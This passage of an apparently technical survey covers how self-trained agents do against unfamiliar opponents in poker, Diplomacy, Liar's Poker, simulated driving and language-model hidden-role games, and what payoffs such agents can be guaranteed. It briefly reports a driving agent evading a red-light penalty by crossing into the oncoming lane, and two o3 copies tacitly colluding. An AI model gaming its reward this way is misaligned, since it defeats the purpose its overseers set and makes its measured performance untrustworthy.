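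MacQueen notes that multiplayer hold'em is too large for the algorithms in the thesis. With six players and 30 profiles, there would be 30⁶ = 729 million match-ups instead of 27,000. Researchers would have to sample them and estimate the payoffs from simulated hands, precisely enough to detect very small differences. They would also need best responses in 15 pairwise games, and these are already infeasible to compute exactly in two-player no-limit hold'em. Finally, they would have to replace SGDecompose's table of payoffs for every ending with something more compact, probably a neural network.

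The part of the conjecture about professionals is also hard to test, because people cannot write down their strategies. Researchers would have to model their play from records of real hands, and errors in the models could make δ look larger or smaller than it is.

It would be much easier to train several hold'em agents separately, seat them at the same tables and measure how far each one's winnings fall. This would show whether the agents are safe against one another, but not whether pairwise structure is the reason.

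## How have self-trained agents fared against opponents they never trained with?

No theorem covers the multiplayer games people actually play, so the evidence comes from matches. Researchers have tested self-trained agents against poker professionals, Diplomacy players, language models and recorded traffic. Some did very well, while others did far worse than they had against copies of themselves.

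### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that Pluribus, the best-known success, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned from self-play alone, using a version of counterfactual regret minimization that samples hands instead of working through the whole game. To simplify the game, Pluribus treats similar hands as identical and considers between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

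Self-play gave Pluribus a rough strategy for the whole game, which it mostly follows in the first betting round. In later rounds, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation. The search looks only a limited distance ahead, so it must assume what the other players will do after that. Assuming a single fixed strategy could be a serious mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as anything else against an opponent who randomises evenly, but that opponent could switch to paper. Pluribus therefore assumes that each player can choose among four strategies: the one from self-play, and three versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more.

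This prepares Pluribus for some unfamiliar play but offers no guarantee. Brown and Sandholm note that the kind of search they adapted tends to work better on average but can do extremely badly in some cases, so they modified it to reduce that risk.

Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat human players consistently, including elite professionals, rather than to find a Nash equilibrium. Equilibria are hard to compute, and if each player computes one separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

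They tested Pluribus in two formats, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

| | One Pluribus, five professionals | One professional, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| **Professionals** | 13, with five playing at a time | 2, playing separately |
| **Hands** | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| **Result per hand, in thousandths of a big blind** | Pluribus won 48 | the professionals lost 32 |
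| **Standard error** | 25 | 15 |
| **p-value (one-tailed)** | 0.028 | 0.014 |

For comparison, a player who always folds loses 250 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A correction removes much of the luck from the results, but the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of 48 still runs from about −1 to 97, so its size is uncertain.

Only the format with five professionals tests whether Pluribus is safe against opponents it never trained with. The other format measures how well one professional does in a group of Pluribus copies. Pluribus did well in both, but not every agent does.

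The professionals had a fair chance to find weaknesses, because they knew which player was Pluribus and it never adapted to them. But the organisers asked them not to collude, which the rules of poker forbid, and not to use software to work out their strategy. Their pay also depended on their own winnings, so nobody had a reason to lose money in order to hurt Pluribus.

Hold'em may also be an unusually favourable game for this kind of test. Most players fold in the first betting round, so many hands soon have only two players left. Because the chips already in the pot are fixed, the rest of the hand is then a two-player constant-sum game. This gives two players fewer chances to hurt a third, but it doesn't restore the minimax guarantee for the whole game, because the cards each player is likely to hold depend on what all six did earlier.

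### Exact Nash strategies in Kuhn poker

Pluribus's success is weak evidence about Nash strategies, because nobody knows how close Pluribus is to an equilibrium. Ganzfried and colleagues tested Nash strategies directly in three-player Kuhn poker. Their agent used a strategy from the family of exact equilibria that Szafron and colleagues had worked out, rather than one learned by self-play. Ganzfried's group chose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, assuming the other players also use strategies from that family.

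The opponents were ten programs from a class project, which used neural networks, CFR, opponent modeling or hand-written rules. Every group of three agents played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards in every order to reduce the effect of luck. Each agent played 8.1 million hands.

The Nash agent came first with 281,000 chips, or about 0.035 per hand. The next two agents won 254,000 and 232,000. A second equilibrium strategy from the same family did equally well.

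This result shows that a Nash strategy can do well against opponents who don't play equilibrium strategies, but the evidence has weaknesses. One of the class agents lost 956,000 chips, so the competition was largely about who could win the most from it. The published payoffs also add up to −177,000 chips, though they should add up to 0 in a zero-sum game. Ganzfried and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy, which is more than six times the Nash agent's lead over the runner-up.

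They also report only each agent's total over all 45 pairs of opponents, so the Nash agent may have lost to some pairs. They caution that the result may not apply to other games.

### Liar's Poker and mahjong

Liar's Poker keeps all the players involved until the end of each round. Each player has a private set of digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may raise once more. The final bidder wins 1 from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays 1 to each otherwise.

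Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly on a small three-player version with three-digit hands and only the digits 1 to 3. Its self-play method converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but has no such guarantee with three players. Solly then faced three kinds of unfamiliar opponent.

- **Two elite human players.** The humans had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly won an average of 0.17 per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15. This is consistent with no advantage at all, and about 300 hands would have been necessary to make the same average statistically significant.
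- **Two copies of OpenAI's o3.** Solly lost 0.03 per hand, while one copy won 0.15 and the other lost 0.12. The copies hardly ever bluffed, so a bid by one revealed its hand to the other. Dewey and colleagues call this a subtle form of collusion, though the copies had not agreed on anything. It was a preliminary test.
- **A trained exploiter.** A neural network that trained against two frozen copies of Solly won about 0.25 per hand. A player who won every hand by bidding would win 2.

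Only one of the three players changed strategy, so the exploiter's result is an estimate of Solly's deviation gain. The two copies of Solly shared the loss, each losing about 0.125 on average. Nobody trained a pair of exploiters to estimate Solly's vulnerability.

Mahjong, usually a four-player game, provides less evidence about self-play. According to *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026), the program Suphx can beat most top human players of the Japanese form on the website Tenhou, while the four-player international form remains unsolved. But Suphx first learned by imitation, as did Meowjong, a program for three-player mahjong (*Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Agents for Sparrow Mahjong*, 2025). The agents in *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) also began by imitating bots from the Botzone platform. After further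 training, these agents all overtook the bots they had imitated, and one group also beat the platform's top-ranked bot. These results show that agents that start by imitating existing play can do well against unfamiliar opponents, but not that self-play alone would have been enough.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

In seven-player Diplomacy, self-play from scratch produced an agent that was almost unbeatable among copies of itself but mediocre among other agents. Players compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares, so three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. The scores always add up to 100%, so an equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

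Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human data. Its two-player version had beaten top human players. Players could not talk to one another, and in each test one agent played against six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
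| **DORA from another run** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **Human-initialised agent** | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| **Human-initialised agent** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **DORA** | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and searches one turn ahead. The human-initialised agent used a training method similar to DORA's, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept taking its candidate orders from those networks during training.

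DORA scored less than an equal share against copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot scored far less against copies of DORA. A single agent usually did badly in a group of identical opponents, even if it was stronger in other matchups. The human-initialised agent scored more than twice an equal share against SearchBot but almost nothing against DORA.

The two runs of DORA differed only in their random starting points, yet each scored well below an equal share of 14.3% when it played among copies of the other. One scored 7.5% and the other 3.2%, so the second had a vulnerability of at least 11 percentage points to opponents trained by the same method. MacQueen and Wright's theorem limits such losses when δ and γ are small, so unless the runs were far from a CCE, the game cannot have been close to a subgame stable CSP game near these strategies.

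Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the failure to the need for alliances. Players often have to cooperate to make progress, and an attack may succeed only if another player's unit supports it with an order that matches exactly. In a simplified example, players A and B can take territory from C if one attacks and the other supports, so they have two possible plans.

- Plan 1: A attacks and B supports.
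- Plan 2: B attacks and A supports.

If A and B follow the same plan, each gains 1 and C loses 2. If they follow different plans, nobody gains or loses. Each plan is an equilibrium because neither ally can gain by changing alone. But if A learned plan 1 and B learned plan 2, both attack and neither supports, so the alliance fails. Real games involve many such choices, including whom to attack and where.

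Six copies of one agent share all these habits, while the seventh player cannot cooperate effectively with any of them and is therefore also likely to become their victim. The example is zero-sum, but C's loss depends on whether the other two players make matching choices. In any polymatrix approximation of the game, at least one of C's payoffs is off by at least 1, which is half the range of C's payoffs.

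### Training that stays close to human play

One remedy is to make self-play learn the conventions that people use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this with an agent called Diplodocus. Starting from human data is not enough, because they found that ordinary self-play gradually moves away from human play. Their method keeps a penalty for unhuman moves throughout training. Each player maximises

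payoff − λ × [distance between the player's strategy and human play].

The distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and becomes large when a player often chooses moves that people almost never choose. A neural network that has learned to predict human moves stands in for human play. After enough rounds of calculation, the probability of each move is approximately proportional to

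[probability that a human would play it] × e^(average payoff of the move / λ).

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer move earns 0.05 more. The player chooses the rarer move about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% with λ = 0.01. It therefore imitates people when λ is large and mostly maximises payoff when λ is small.

Diplodocus uses several values of λ at once.

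1. On each turn in self-play, the program calculates an approximate equilibrium in which the players' values of λ vary at random. Some behave much like people, and others play more strongly.
2. Its networks learn from these equilibria which moves are promising and how good each position is.
3. In a real game, Diplodocus expects the other players to follow the same mixture, but uses a very small λ for its own moves.

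Diplodocus learns to cooperate with players who follow human conventions while making fewer mistakes than they do. Its training method is no-regret for the payoff with the penalty included, and in two-player zero-sum games it converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game. Neither result limits how badly Diplodocus can do against six opponents it never trained with.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of them was a program but not which. Four programs played 50 games each. The table gives their average scores and their ranks by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

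| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of λ. BRBot trained to play a best response to the network that imitates people. Its score suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a reasonable model of human players. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

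DORA has faced three types of unfamiliar player: programs that resemble people, independently trained agents, and people. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats these as distinct tests. DORA scored 11.0% among copies of SearchBot and 2.2% to 7.5% among copies of other self-trained agents, and a retrained version scored 13% in a tournament among people. It did worst among other self-trained agents, probably because six copies of such an agent coordinate much better than six people who do not know one another. The people were also paid by the hour to discourage collusion, which may have helped DORA.

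### Driving among recorded and rule-based cars

The same problem appears in simulated driving, where the agent has to fit in with other road users rather than beat them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving agents in traffic with up to 32 road users. Each agent earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They then tested the agent among copies of itself and among recordings of real traffic, in 10,000 nine-second scenes it had not trained on.

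A second version of the agent also had a penalty for driving differently from people, similar to the one in Diplodocus. It learned how people drive from just 30 minutes of recordings.

| | Self-play only | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| **Collisions among copies** | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| **Collisions in recorded traffic** | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| **Collisions in recorded traffic that the agent caused** | 2.1% | 0.7% |
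| **Left the road in recorded traffic** | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| **Reached the destination safely in recorded traffic** | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The agent trained only by self-play collided nearly three times as often in recorded traffic as it did among copies of itself. Adding human driving data to its training reduced the collisions the agent caused by two thirds, but it also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. With three hours of human data, the success rate rose to 97.3%. The recorded cars can't react to the agent, so some collisions were unavoidable, and the test doesn't show how real drivers would respond.

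Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested their self-trained drivers in CARLA, a simulator whose other cars follow fixed rules. On one benchmark, the better of their models scored 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow, an earlier self-trained system, scored 93. Some failures involved unfamiliar drivers. When the agent tried to pass a car while another approached, the agent and the approaching car both braked and stayed stuck because neither made room.

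But most of the gap had other causes. Many of the red-light violations occurred because the training rules differed from CARLA's, and the agent sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. Gigaflow's scores show that self-play can prepare an agent for rule-based traffic, but Cornelisse and colleagues note that this took nine separately tuned reward terms and highly varied training conditions.

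### Language models in hidden-role games

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained language models on games for four to six players, some of whom have secret roles. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves secretly know each other and try to deceive the four other players, who must identify them and vote them out before the werewolves kill too many.

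Qwen3-4B, a small model, first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. It then learned from wins and losses alone, in one of three set-ups. In self-play, it controlled every player on both sides. In the other two, it controlled either one player or a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model.

Forty steps of self-play raised the win rate against Gemma from 56.7% to 68.6%. The model had not played Gemma in this stage, but it had imitated some of Gemma's winning turns earlier. On three games that were not part of training, its win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.8%. Training broke down around step 90, when the model began to produce text until it reached the length limit, and restarting did not help.

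Training one player at a time against Gemma was more stable and reached 81.1% on the training games. He and colleagues then tested this model against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in its training. The table gives its win rates across all six games.

| Side that the trained model played | Opponent | Before learning from wins | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | Gemma (training opponent) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
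| **Majority** | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| **Hidden** | Gemma (training opponent) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| **Hidden** | Qwen3.8 (unseen) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

On the majority side, the model learned to share information and vote with its teammates, which works against any opponent. On the hidden side, it learned to deceive Gemma, but its deceptions were no more effective against Qwen3.8 than before. Averaging the two sides' results would have obscured this difference.

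The test also included no unfamiliar teammates, because the trained model always controlled its whole team. Its partners were copies of itself with the same habits, and the lesson from Diplomacy is that such partners make an agent look better than it is.

### Does success in poker make a theorem unnecessary?

Brown and Sandholm conclude from Pluribus's results that self-play combined with search can produce superhuman strategies in some large multiplayer games despite the lack of guarantees. One could argue from this that testing an agent against good opponents is enough, without theorems. Such a test is the most useful evidence if the agent will face similar opponents under similar rules, and it is more relevant than a bound on losses to an attack that nobody will attempt.

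Testing an agent against a finite set of opponents measures its average result against them but doesn't bound its losses to others. Suppose one in every 50 groups of five opponents could badly beat the agent, and it meets a new random group on each of 12 days. The chance that it never meets a dangerous group is 0.98¹², or about 78%. Playing more hands against the same opponents makes the average more precise but doesn't make the test less likely to miss a dangerous group.

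The average also depends on who is in the set and how much each opponent counts. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes 1.33 million games of the card game Exploding Kittens between trained agents, simple programs and language models. The agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents, because some agents won heavily against weak opponents while others narrowly beat nearly everyone. Neither ranking shows how an agent would do against an opponent outside the set.

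Attacks on KataGo and the two-player DORA showed that even in two-player games, beating top humans does not prove an agent is safe. In multiplayer games, several opponents can attack at once, but of the multiplayer agents described here, only Solly faced an opponent trained to beat it, and that opponent had just one seat.

Success in poker also doesn't predict success in other games. Noam Brown helped build both the poker agent Pluribus and the Diplomacy agent DORA, which combine regret-based self-play with search, but only Pluribus did well against unfamiliar opponents in its full multiplayer game. The seven-player DORA's problem could not have shown up in its self-play scores, because seven copies of any agent average exactly one-seventh (14.3%), whatever conventions they have learned.

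## What can an agent be promised when the game has no such structure?

In games such as the majority vote game, the polymatrix bound is as wide as the whole payoff range. An agent still has a guaranteed payoff in these games, but it is either low or depends on how the opponents behave.

### The maxmin payoff

Every player in a finite game has a maxmin payoff, the highest average payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the others do. If the game is small enough to write out, a linear program finds it:

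maximise v, subject to [sum of x(a) · u(a, b) over the agent's actions a] ≥ v for every combination b of the opponents' actions,

where x(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a. The guarantee also holds against a team. Three opponents with ten actions each give 1,000 such constraints, and six opponents give a million.

In card games, where the opponents' worst attack is hard to calculate, the agent can treat the opponents as a single player who sees all their cards. This gives a two-player zero-sum game, which CFR can solve if it is small enough. The game's value is a valid guarantee because the real opponents know less than this single player, but for the same reason it may be lower than the true maxmin payoff.

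The maxmin payoff is often too low to be useful because it is calculated as if every opponent would do anything to hurt the agent. It is −½ in the majority vote game, where everyone earns 0 in equilibrium, and 6 in the Lemonade Stand Game, where an equal share is 8. A poker player preparing for five opponents who pooled their cards would probably fold many hands that are profitable at an ordinary table.

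The price of caution varies from game to game, though. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011) describes a two-player game in which the first player earns one of these payoffs:

| | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 100 | 40 |
| **Action 2** | 60 | 50 |

Action 2 guarantees the player 50 points. In the only equilibrium, the player chooses each action half the time and earns 52, but the same strategy earns only 45 against an opponent who always picks action 2. A cautious player who always picks action 2 gives up 2 points of the equilibrium payoff to avoid possibly falling 7 points below it.

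*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise that also covers games with many players. The agent assumes that each opponent i tries to hurt it with probability εᵢ and otherwise plays a best response, and the agent plays a best response to that mixture. Such an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard if every εᵢ is below 1.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 to the other, and both lose 10 if neither swerves. The ordinary mixed equilibrium has each driver swerve 90% of the time. Ganzfried shows that this remains the agent's strategy when ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the agent should always swerve, which is the maxmin strategy.

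With several opponents, the compromise can miss the main danger, which is that opponents deviate together. Ganzfried's definition considers only the harm that each opponent can do while the others keep to their strategies. In the majority vote game, everyone choosing 0 is a safe equilibrium for every ε, but the agent loses a full point if two opponents switch together.

### An equal share of the total

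Ge and colleagues set a more ambitious target for symmetric constant-sum games. In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and a player's payoff depends on which actions the others choose but not on who chooses them. Seats in poker or Diplomacy differ, but assigning them at random makes the game symmetric. If n players share a total payoff of C, an equal share is an average payoff of C/n. Subtracting C/n from every payoff makes the total 0, so from here on an equal share is a payoff of 0.

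Suppose that all the opponents use the same strategy y, and that the agent knows it.

1. If the agent also uses y, all n players have the same average payoff by symmetry. These payoffs add up to 0, so the agent earns 0. Its best response to y must earn at least as much.
2. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If y happens to be that strategy, no response earns the agent more than 0.

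The agent can therefore guarantee itself an equal share, but no more. The next table shows what happens without these assumptions. Each cell gives the agent's payoff if both sides play as well as they can.

| | Opponents commit first and the agent responds | Agent commits first and the opponents respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents use one common strategy** | 0 in every game | −½ in the majority vote game |
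| **Opponents may use different strategies** | −½ in the minority game | −½ in the majority vote game |

Ge and colleagues draw two impossibility results from this. In some games, if opponents may use different strategies from one another, the agent may be unable to get an equal share even when those strategies never change. In the minority game, for example, the agent loses ½ per round against two opponents who always choose different numbers, even if it knows both strategies in advance.

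Having the opponents all play the same strategy is not enough either if they can adapt without limit. In the majority vote game, two opponents who always know the agent's current probabilities can make it lose at least ½ per round, however it changes its strategy.

An agent can therefore secure an equal share in every symmetric constant-sum game only if its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the agent to follow. The agent also has to learn what that strategy is, because no fixed strategy in the majority vote game breaks even both against two opponents who always choose 0 and against two who always choose 1. An agent that trains by self-play and then stops learning has no guarantee of an equal share, even against opponents who meet both conditions.

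### Why a large pool of players nearly meets the first condition

Unseen opponents rarely all use the same strategy, but Ge and colleagues showed that if a platform seats its users at random, facing them is almost the same on average as facing opponents who do.

Suppose the platform has N users, and let ȳ be the average of their strategies. Playing against n − 1 independent copies of ȳ is equivalent to drawing n − 1 users at random with the possibility of drawing the same user twice. A real table never seats anyone twice. The two situations differ only when a repeat occurs, which has a probability of at most (n − 2)²/N. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the agent's average payoffs in the two situations differ by at most

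2(n − 2)²/N.

For four players drawn from 10,000 users, this is 0.0008. For six players drawn from 100 users, it is 0.32, which is too large to be of much use.

For example, a pool might contain 100 majority vote players, half of whom always choose 0 and half of whom always choose 1. An agent that always chooses 0 meets two opponents who choose 1 in about 25% of games, and loses 1 each time. In about 50% of games its opponents disagree, and it wins ½. Its average is about 0.005 per game, close to the 0 it would earn against two opponents who each flip a fair coin. If 60 of the 100 players always chose 1, the same agent would lose about 0.12 per game, and to avoid this it would have to discover that 1 was the more popular choice.

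The average strategy of a large pool is unlikely to change quickly in response to one player, so Ge and colleagues consider the second condition realistic too. But the argument depends on random seating, because friends who choose the same table, or a fixed group that meets every week, can still play like the two opponents in the minority game. The result is also an average over many tables, so the agent may still lose heavily at some of them.

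### Three ways to learn an equal share

Ge and colleagues assume that the agent plays T rounds, knows the rules and sees every opponent's action after each round. Which algorithm works best depends on how fast the opponents' common strategy changes.

**Fixed opponents.** The agent can use Hedge, a standard no-regret rule. Hedge starts with equal weights on all actions. After each round, it multiplies an action's weight by e^(η × the payoff that the action would have earned), where η is a learning rate, and it then chooses actions in proportion to their weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average payoff is at least

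u* − K√(log(A/δ)/T),

where u* is the payoff of the best action against the opponents, A is the number of actions and K is a constant. Since copying the opponents would earn 0, at least one action earns 0 or more, so u* is never negative.

This can take many rounds. Suppose the two opponents in the majority vote game each choose 0 with probability 0.49. Always choosing 1 then earns the agent about 0.01 a round, and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Payoffs vary so much by chance that the gap between the two choices takes about 5,000 rounds to exceed two standard errors.

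**Slowly changing opponents.** No-regret learning is no longer enough, because the best fixed action may do badly. If both opponents choose 0 for the first half of the match and 1 for the second, every fixed choice loses an average of ½ per round. Ge and colleagues therefore use an algorithm with low dynamic regret, a measure that compares the agent with the best action in each round. The algorithm runs copies of Hedge over many overlapping stretches of time, gives more weight to copies that have done well, and follows one copy in each round.

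The guarantee depends on how much the opponents' play changes. Let V be the sum, over T rounds, of the largest change in any action's expected payoff from one round to the next. The agent's average payoff falls short of what the best action in each round would earn by at most about (V/T)^(1/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This shortfall vanishes as T grows if V grows more slowly than T.

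If the opponents change somewhat faster, the agent can copy the action that one particular opponent took in the previous round. That action is a random draw from the strategy that all the opponents were using. If the opponents have not changed strategy since then, all n players are using the same strategy and the agent earns 0 on average. Each change lowers the agent's expected payoff for that round by at most the round's contribution to V, and the agent loses at most 1 in the first round. Its average payoff is therefore at least −(V + 1)/T.

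With T = 10,000 and V = 100, copying loses at most 0.0101 a round on average. The dynamic-regret algorithm's error is about 0.2 before the other factors are included. That algorithm can earn more than an equal share, while copying guarantees little more than breaking even. Copying is the better choice when the opponents' mistakes are too small or too brief to be worth learning.

Ge and colleagues also proved that these error rates are nearly the best possible. To see this for copying, suppose the opponents divide the match into V blocks and toss a coin before each one to decide whether they will all choose 0 or all choose 1. An agent can't predict the toss, so it guesses wrong at the start of half the blocks on average and loses 1 each time, for an average total loss of at least V/2.

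In a game such as poker, Hedge would need a separate weight for every complete plan, and the agent never sees an opponent's whole plan, or even the cards the opponent folded. The rates therefore describe what is possible in principle for small, fully observable games.

### Where self-play misses an equal share

Ge and colleagues tested self-play under conditions that should have been easy. All opponents used the same fixed strategy, and the methods that start from imitation had perfect knowledge of it. The researchers compared running Hedge directly against the opponents with simplified versions of the training used for three well-known programs: self-play from scratch, as in Pluribus; self-play that starts from the opponents' strategy, as in the mahjong program Suphx; and the same method with a penalty for moving away from that strategy, similar to the human-regularised training of Diplodocus.

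In the majority vote game, the opponents chose 0 with probability 0.49, so an agent should choose 1. Each method ran 100 times.

| Training method | Runs that ended on the losing choice |
|---|---|
| **Self-play from scratch** | 52% |
| **Self-play from the opponents' strategy** | 48% |
| **The same, with a penalty weight from 0.00001 to 0.01** | 42–50% |
| **Hedge against the opponents** | 0% |

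The copies in self-play push one another towards whichever number happens to get ahead, so a starting point near one half can lead to either equilibrium. The loss was only about 0.01 a round. The penalties were also weak, and a much larger one would have kept the agent close to the opponents' strategy, which earns an equal share by symmetry.

The losses were far greater in the Switch Dominance Game, which Ge and colleagues designed for this purpose. Thirty players each choose A, B or C. If more than 20% of them choose A, the actions rank B, A, C from top to bottom. Otherwise, they rank C, B, A. Each player who chose the top action gains 1, and all the other players split the resulting loss. Each player who chose the middle action also gains 1, which comes from the players who chose the bottom action.

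The 29 opponents chose A with probability 0.399, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.001. Choosing B therefore wins 1 in almost every game. Hedge learned to choose B and averaged +1.00. Every version of self-play learned to choose C and averaged −12.67.

Self-play fails here because the agent's copies change strategy together. While many of them choose A, the best choice is B, so they switch to B. Once 20% or fewer choose A, the best choice becomes C, and they all switch to C. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium, since no player can gain by switching alone. But the real opponents do not switch with the agent. In a typical game, about 12 of them choose A and 17 choose B, and a lone player who chooses C pays nearly all of the A players' winnings.

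These two games show that self-play can miss an equal share, but not how often this happens in games people play. In the majority vote game, Hedge and self-play both produced agents that could lose 1 a round to opponents trained to exploit them, and Ge and colleagues report that all the learned strategies were easy to exploit.

Their method of learning against the opponents' average strategy resembles the training of BRBot, which scored well above an equal share in the Diplomacy tournament.

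### Restricting the game or restricting the opponents

MacQueen and Wright's bound holds against any opponents but only in a restricted class of games, whereas the equal-share results apply to any symmetric constant-sum game if the opponents' play is restricted.

| | Maxmin strategy | Polymatrix decomposition | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | any finite game | close to a subgame stable CSP game | symmetric and constant-sum |
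| **Opponents** | any, even a team | any, even a team | one common strategy that changes slowly |
| **Agent after training** | can stay fixed | can stay fixed | has to keep learning |
| **Guaranteed average payoff** | the maxmin payoff | payoff in the learned profile, less (n − 1)γ + 2δ | an equal share, less an error that shrinks with more rounds |

Equal share has an advantage in the majority vote game, where the decomposition bound is useless but an agent can still learn to break even against a large pool. In four-player rock-paper-scissors, where δ and γ are both 0, a fixed agent that plays each move with equal probability gets an equal share against any opponents, so it doesn't need to learn about them.

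### Learning against unknown opponents

Real opponents usually pursue their own payoffs rather than try to hurt the agent, and they usually change their strategies over time. They may also notice how the agent learns. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) points out that no-regret learning can do badly against such an opponent. In a repeated auction, for example, a seller who knows that a bidder uses certain no-regret algorithms can extract the bidder's entire gain.

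Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a repeated game in which the agent commits to a learning algorithm, and the opponent, who knows the algorithm, responds to maximize its own payoff. The agent knows its own payoffs but has only a list of possible opponent types, each with its own payoffs and a probability. The best no-regret algorithm can be computed efficiently. Without the no-regret requirement, a nearly best algorithm can be computed efficiently if either the game or the list is small. They also give an efficient algorithm that approaches the highest payoff the agent can secure against the least favourable type on the list. This can be higher than the ordinary maxmin payoff, because the opponent hurts the agent only when doing so benefits the opponent. All of these results cover only two players.

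An agent can also estimate its opponents' strategies from their play and respond to the estimate. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) tests this in three-player Kuhn poker. The agent keeps six models, one for each of its two opponents in each of the three seats. It begins with many sample strategies scattered around an equilibrium, and after every hand it gives more weight to the samples that fit what it saw. It plays an equilibrium strategy for a fixed number of hands, then a best response to its models.

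This agent won significantly more than all the others in the experiment, including exact Nash strategies. But the method assumes that opponents act independently and keep the same strategies, and a best response to a wrong model of them can lose badly. The result is evidence that learning about several opponents can increase winnings, but it gives no guarantee against the worst case.

Opponents' strategies are hard to estimate accurately when cards stay hidden. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that in a simple simultaneous game an agent can count each opponent's actions, which also works with several opponents who play independently. Counting fails in poker because the agent often doesn't know which hand an opponent held.

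*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) presents two methods for this problem in two-player games with a fixed opponent. The first models the opponent as a mixture of known playing styles. When such a mixture could reproduce the opponent's strategy, the agent's shortfall from the best response was at most 1% of the shortfall of an agent that assumed a completely random opponent, after only as many games as the opponent had information states. When no mixture fitted, the method did no better than assuming random play. The second method needs no list of styles, and its shortfall on the same measure was 2% to 6% after 100 times as many games.

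The methods provably find the best estimate for the data. The proofs would not carry over directly to two unknown opponents, because the probability of each observation would then contain products of both opponents' probabilities.

### Safe exploitation

An agent that responds to an estimate can itself become easy to exploit. Safe exploitation limits this risk by capping how far the agent's worst-case payoff may fall. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a version for two-player zero-sum games.

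1. The agent counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a deviation as real only when a confidence interval places the frequency more than 0.10 away from its equilibrium level.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent from the smallest deviations that fit the data.
3. It solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. A larger p exploits the model more but is riskier.
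4. It computes the exact exploitability of the resulting strategy and uses the strategy only if this is within the budget. Otherwise, it tries a smaller p.

Because the last step checks the strategy against every possible opponent, a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot make it exceed its budget. In two-player Leduc poker, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for strong evidence before exploiting. It stayed within its budget in an audit of 36,000 hands across three games. A simpler method that used the same estimates but skipped the check had an exploitability 13.6 times the budget. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to the moves an agent makes only to learn about its opponent, again for two players.

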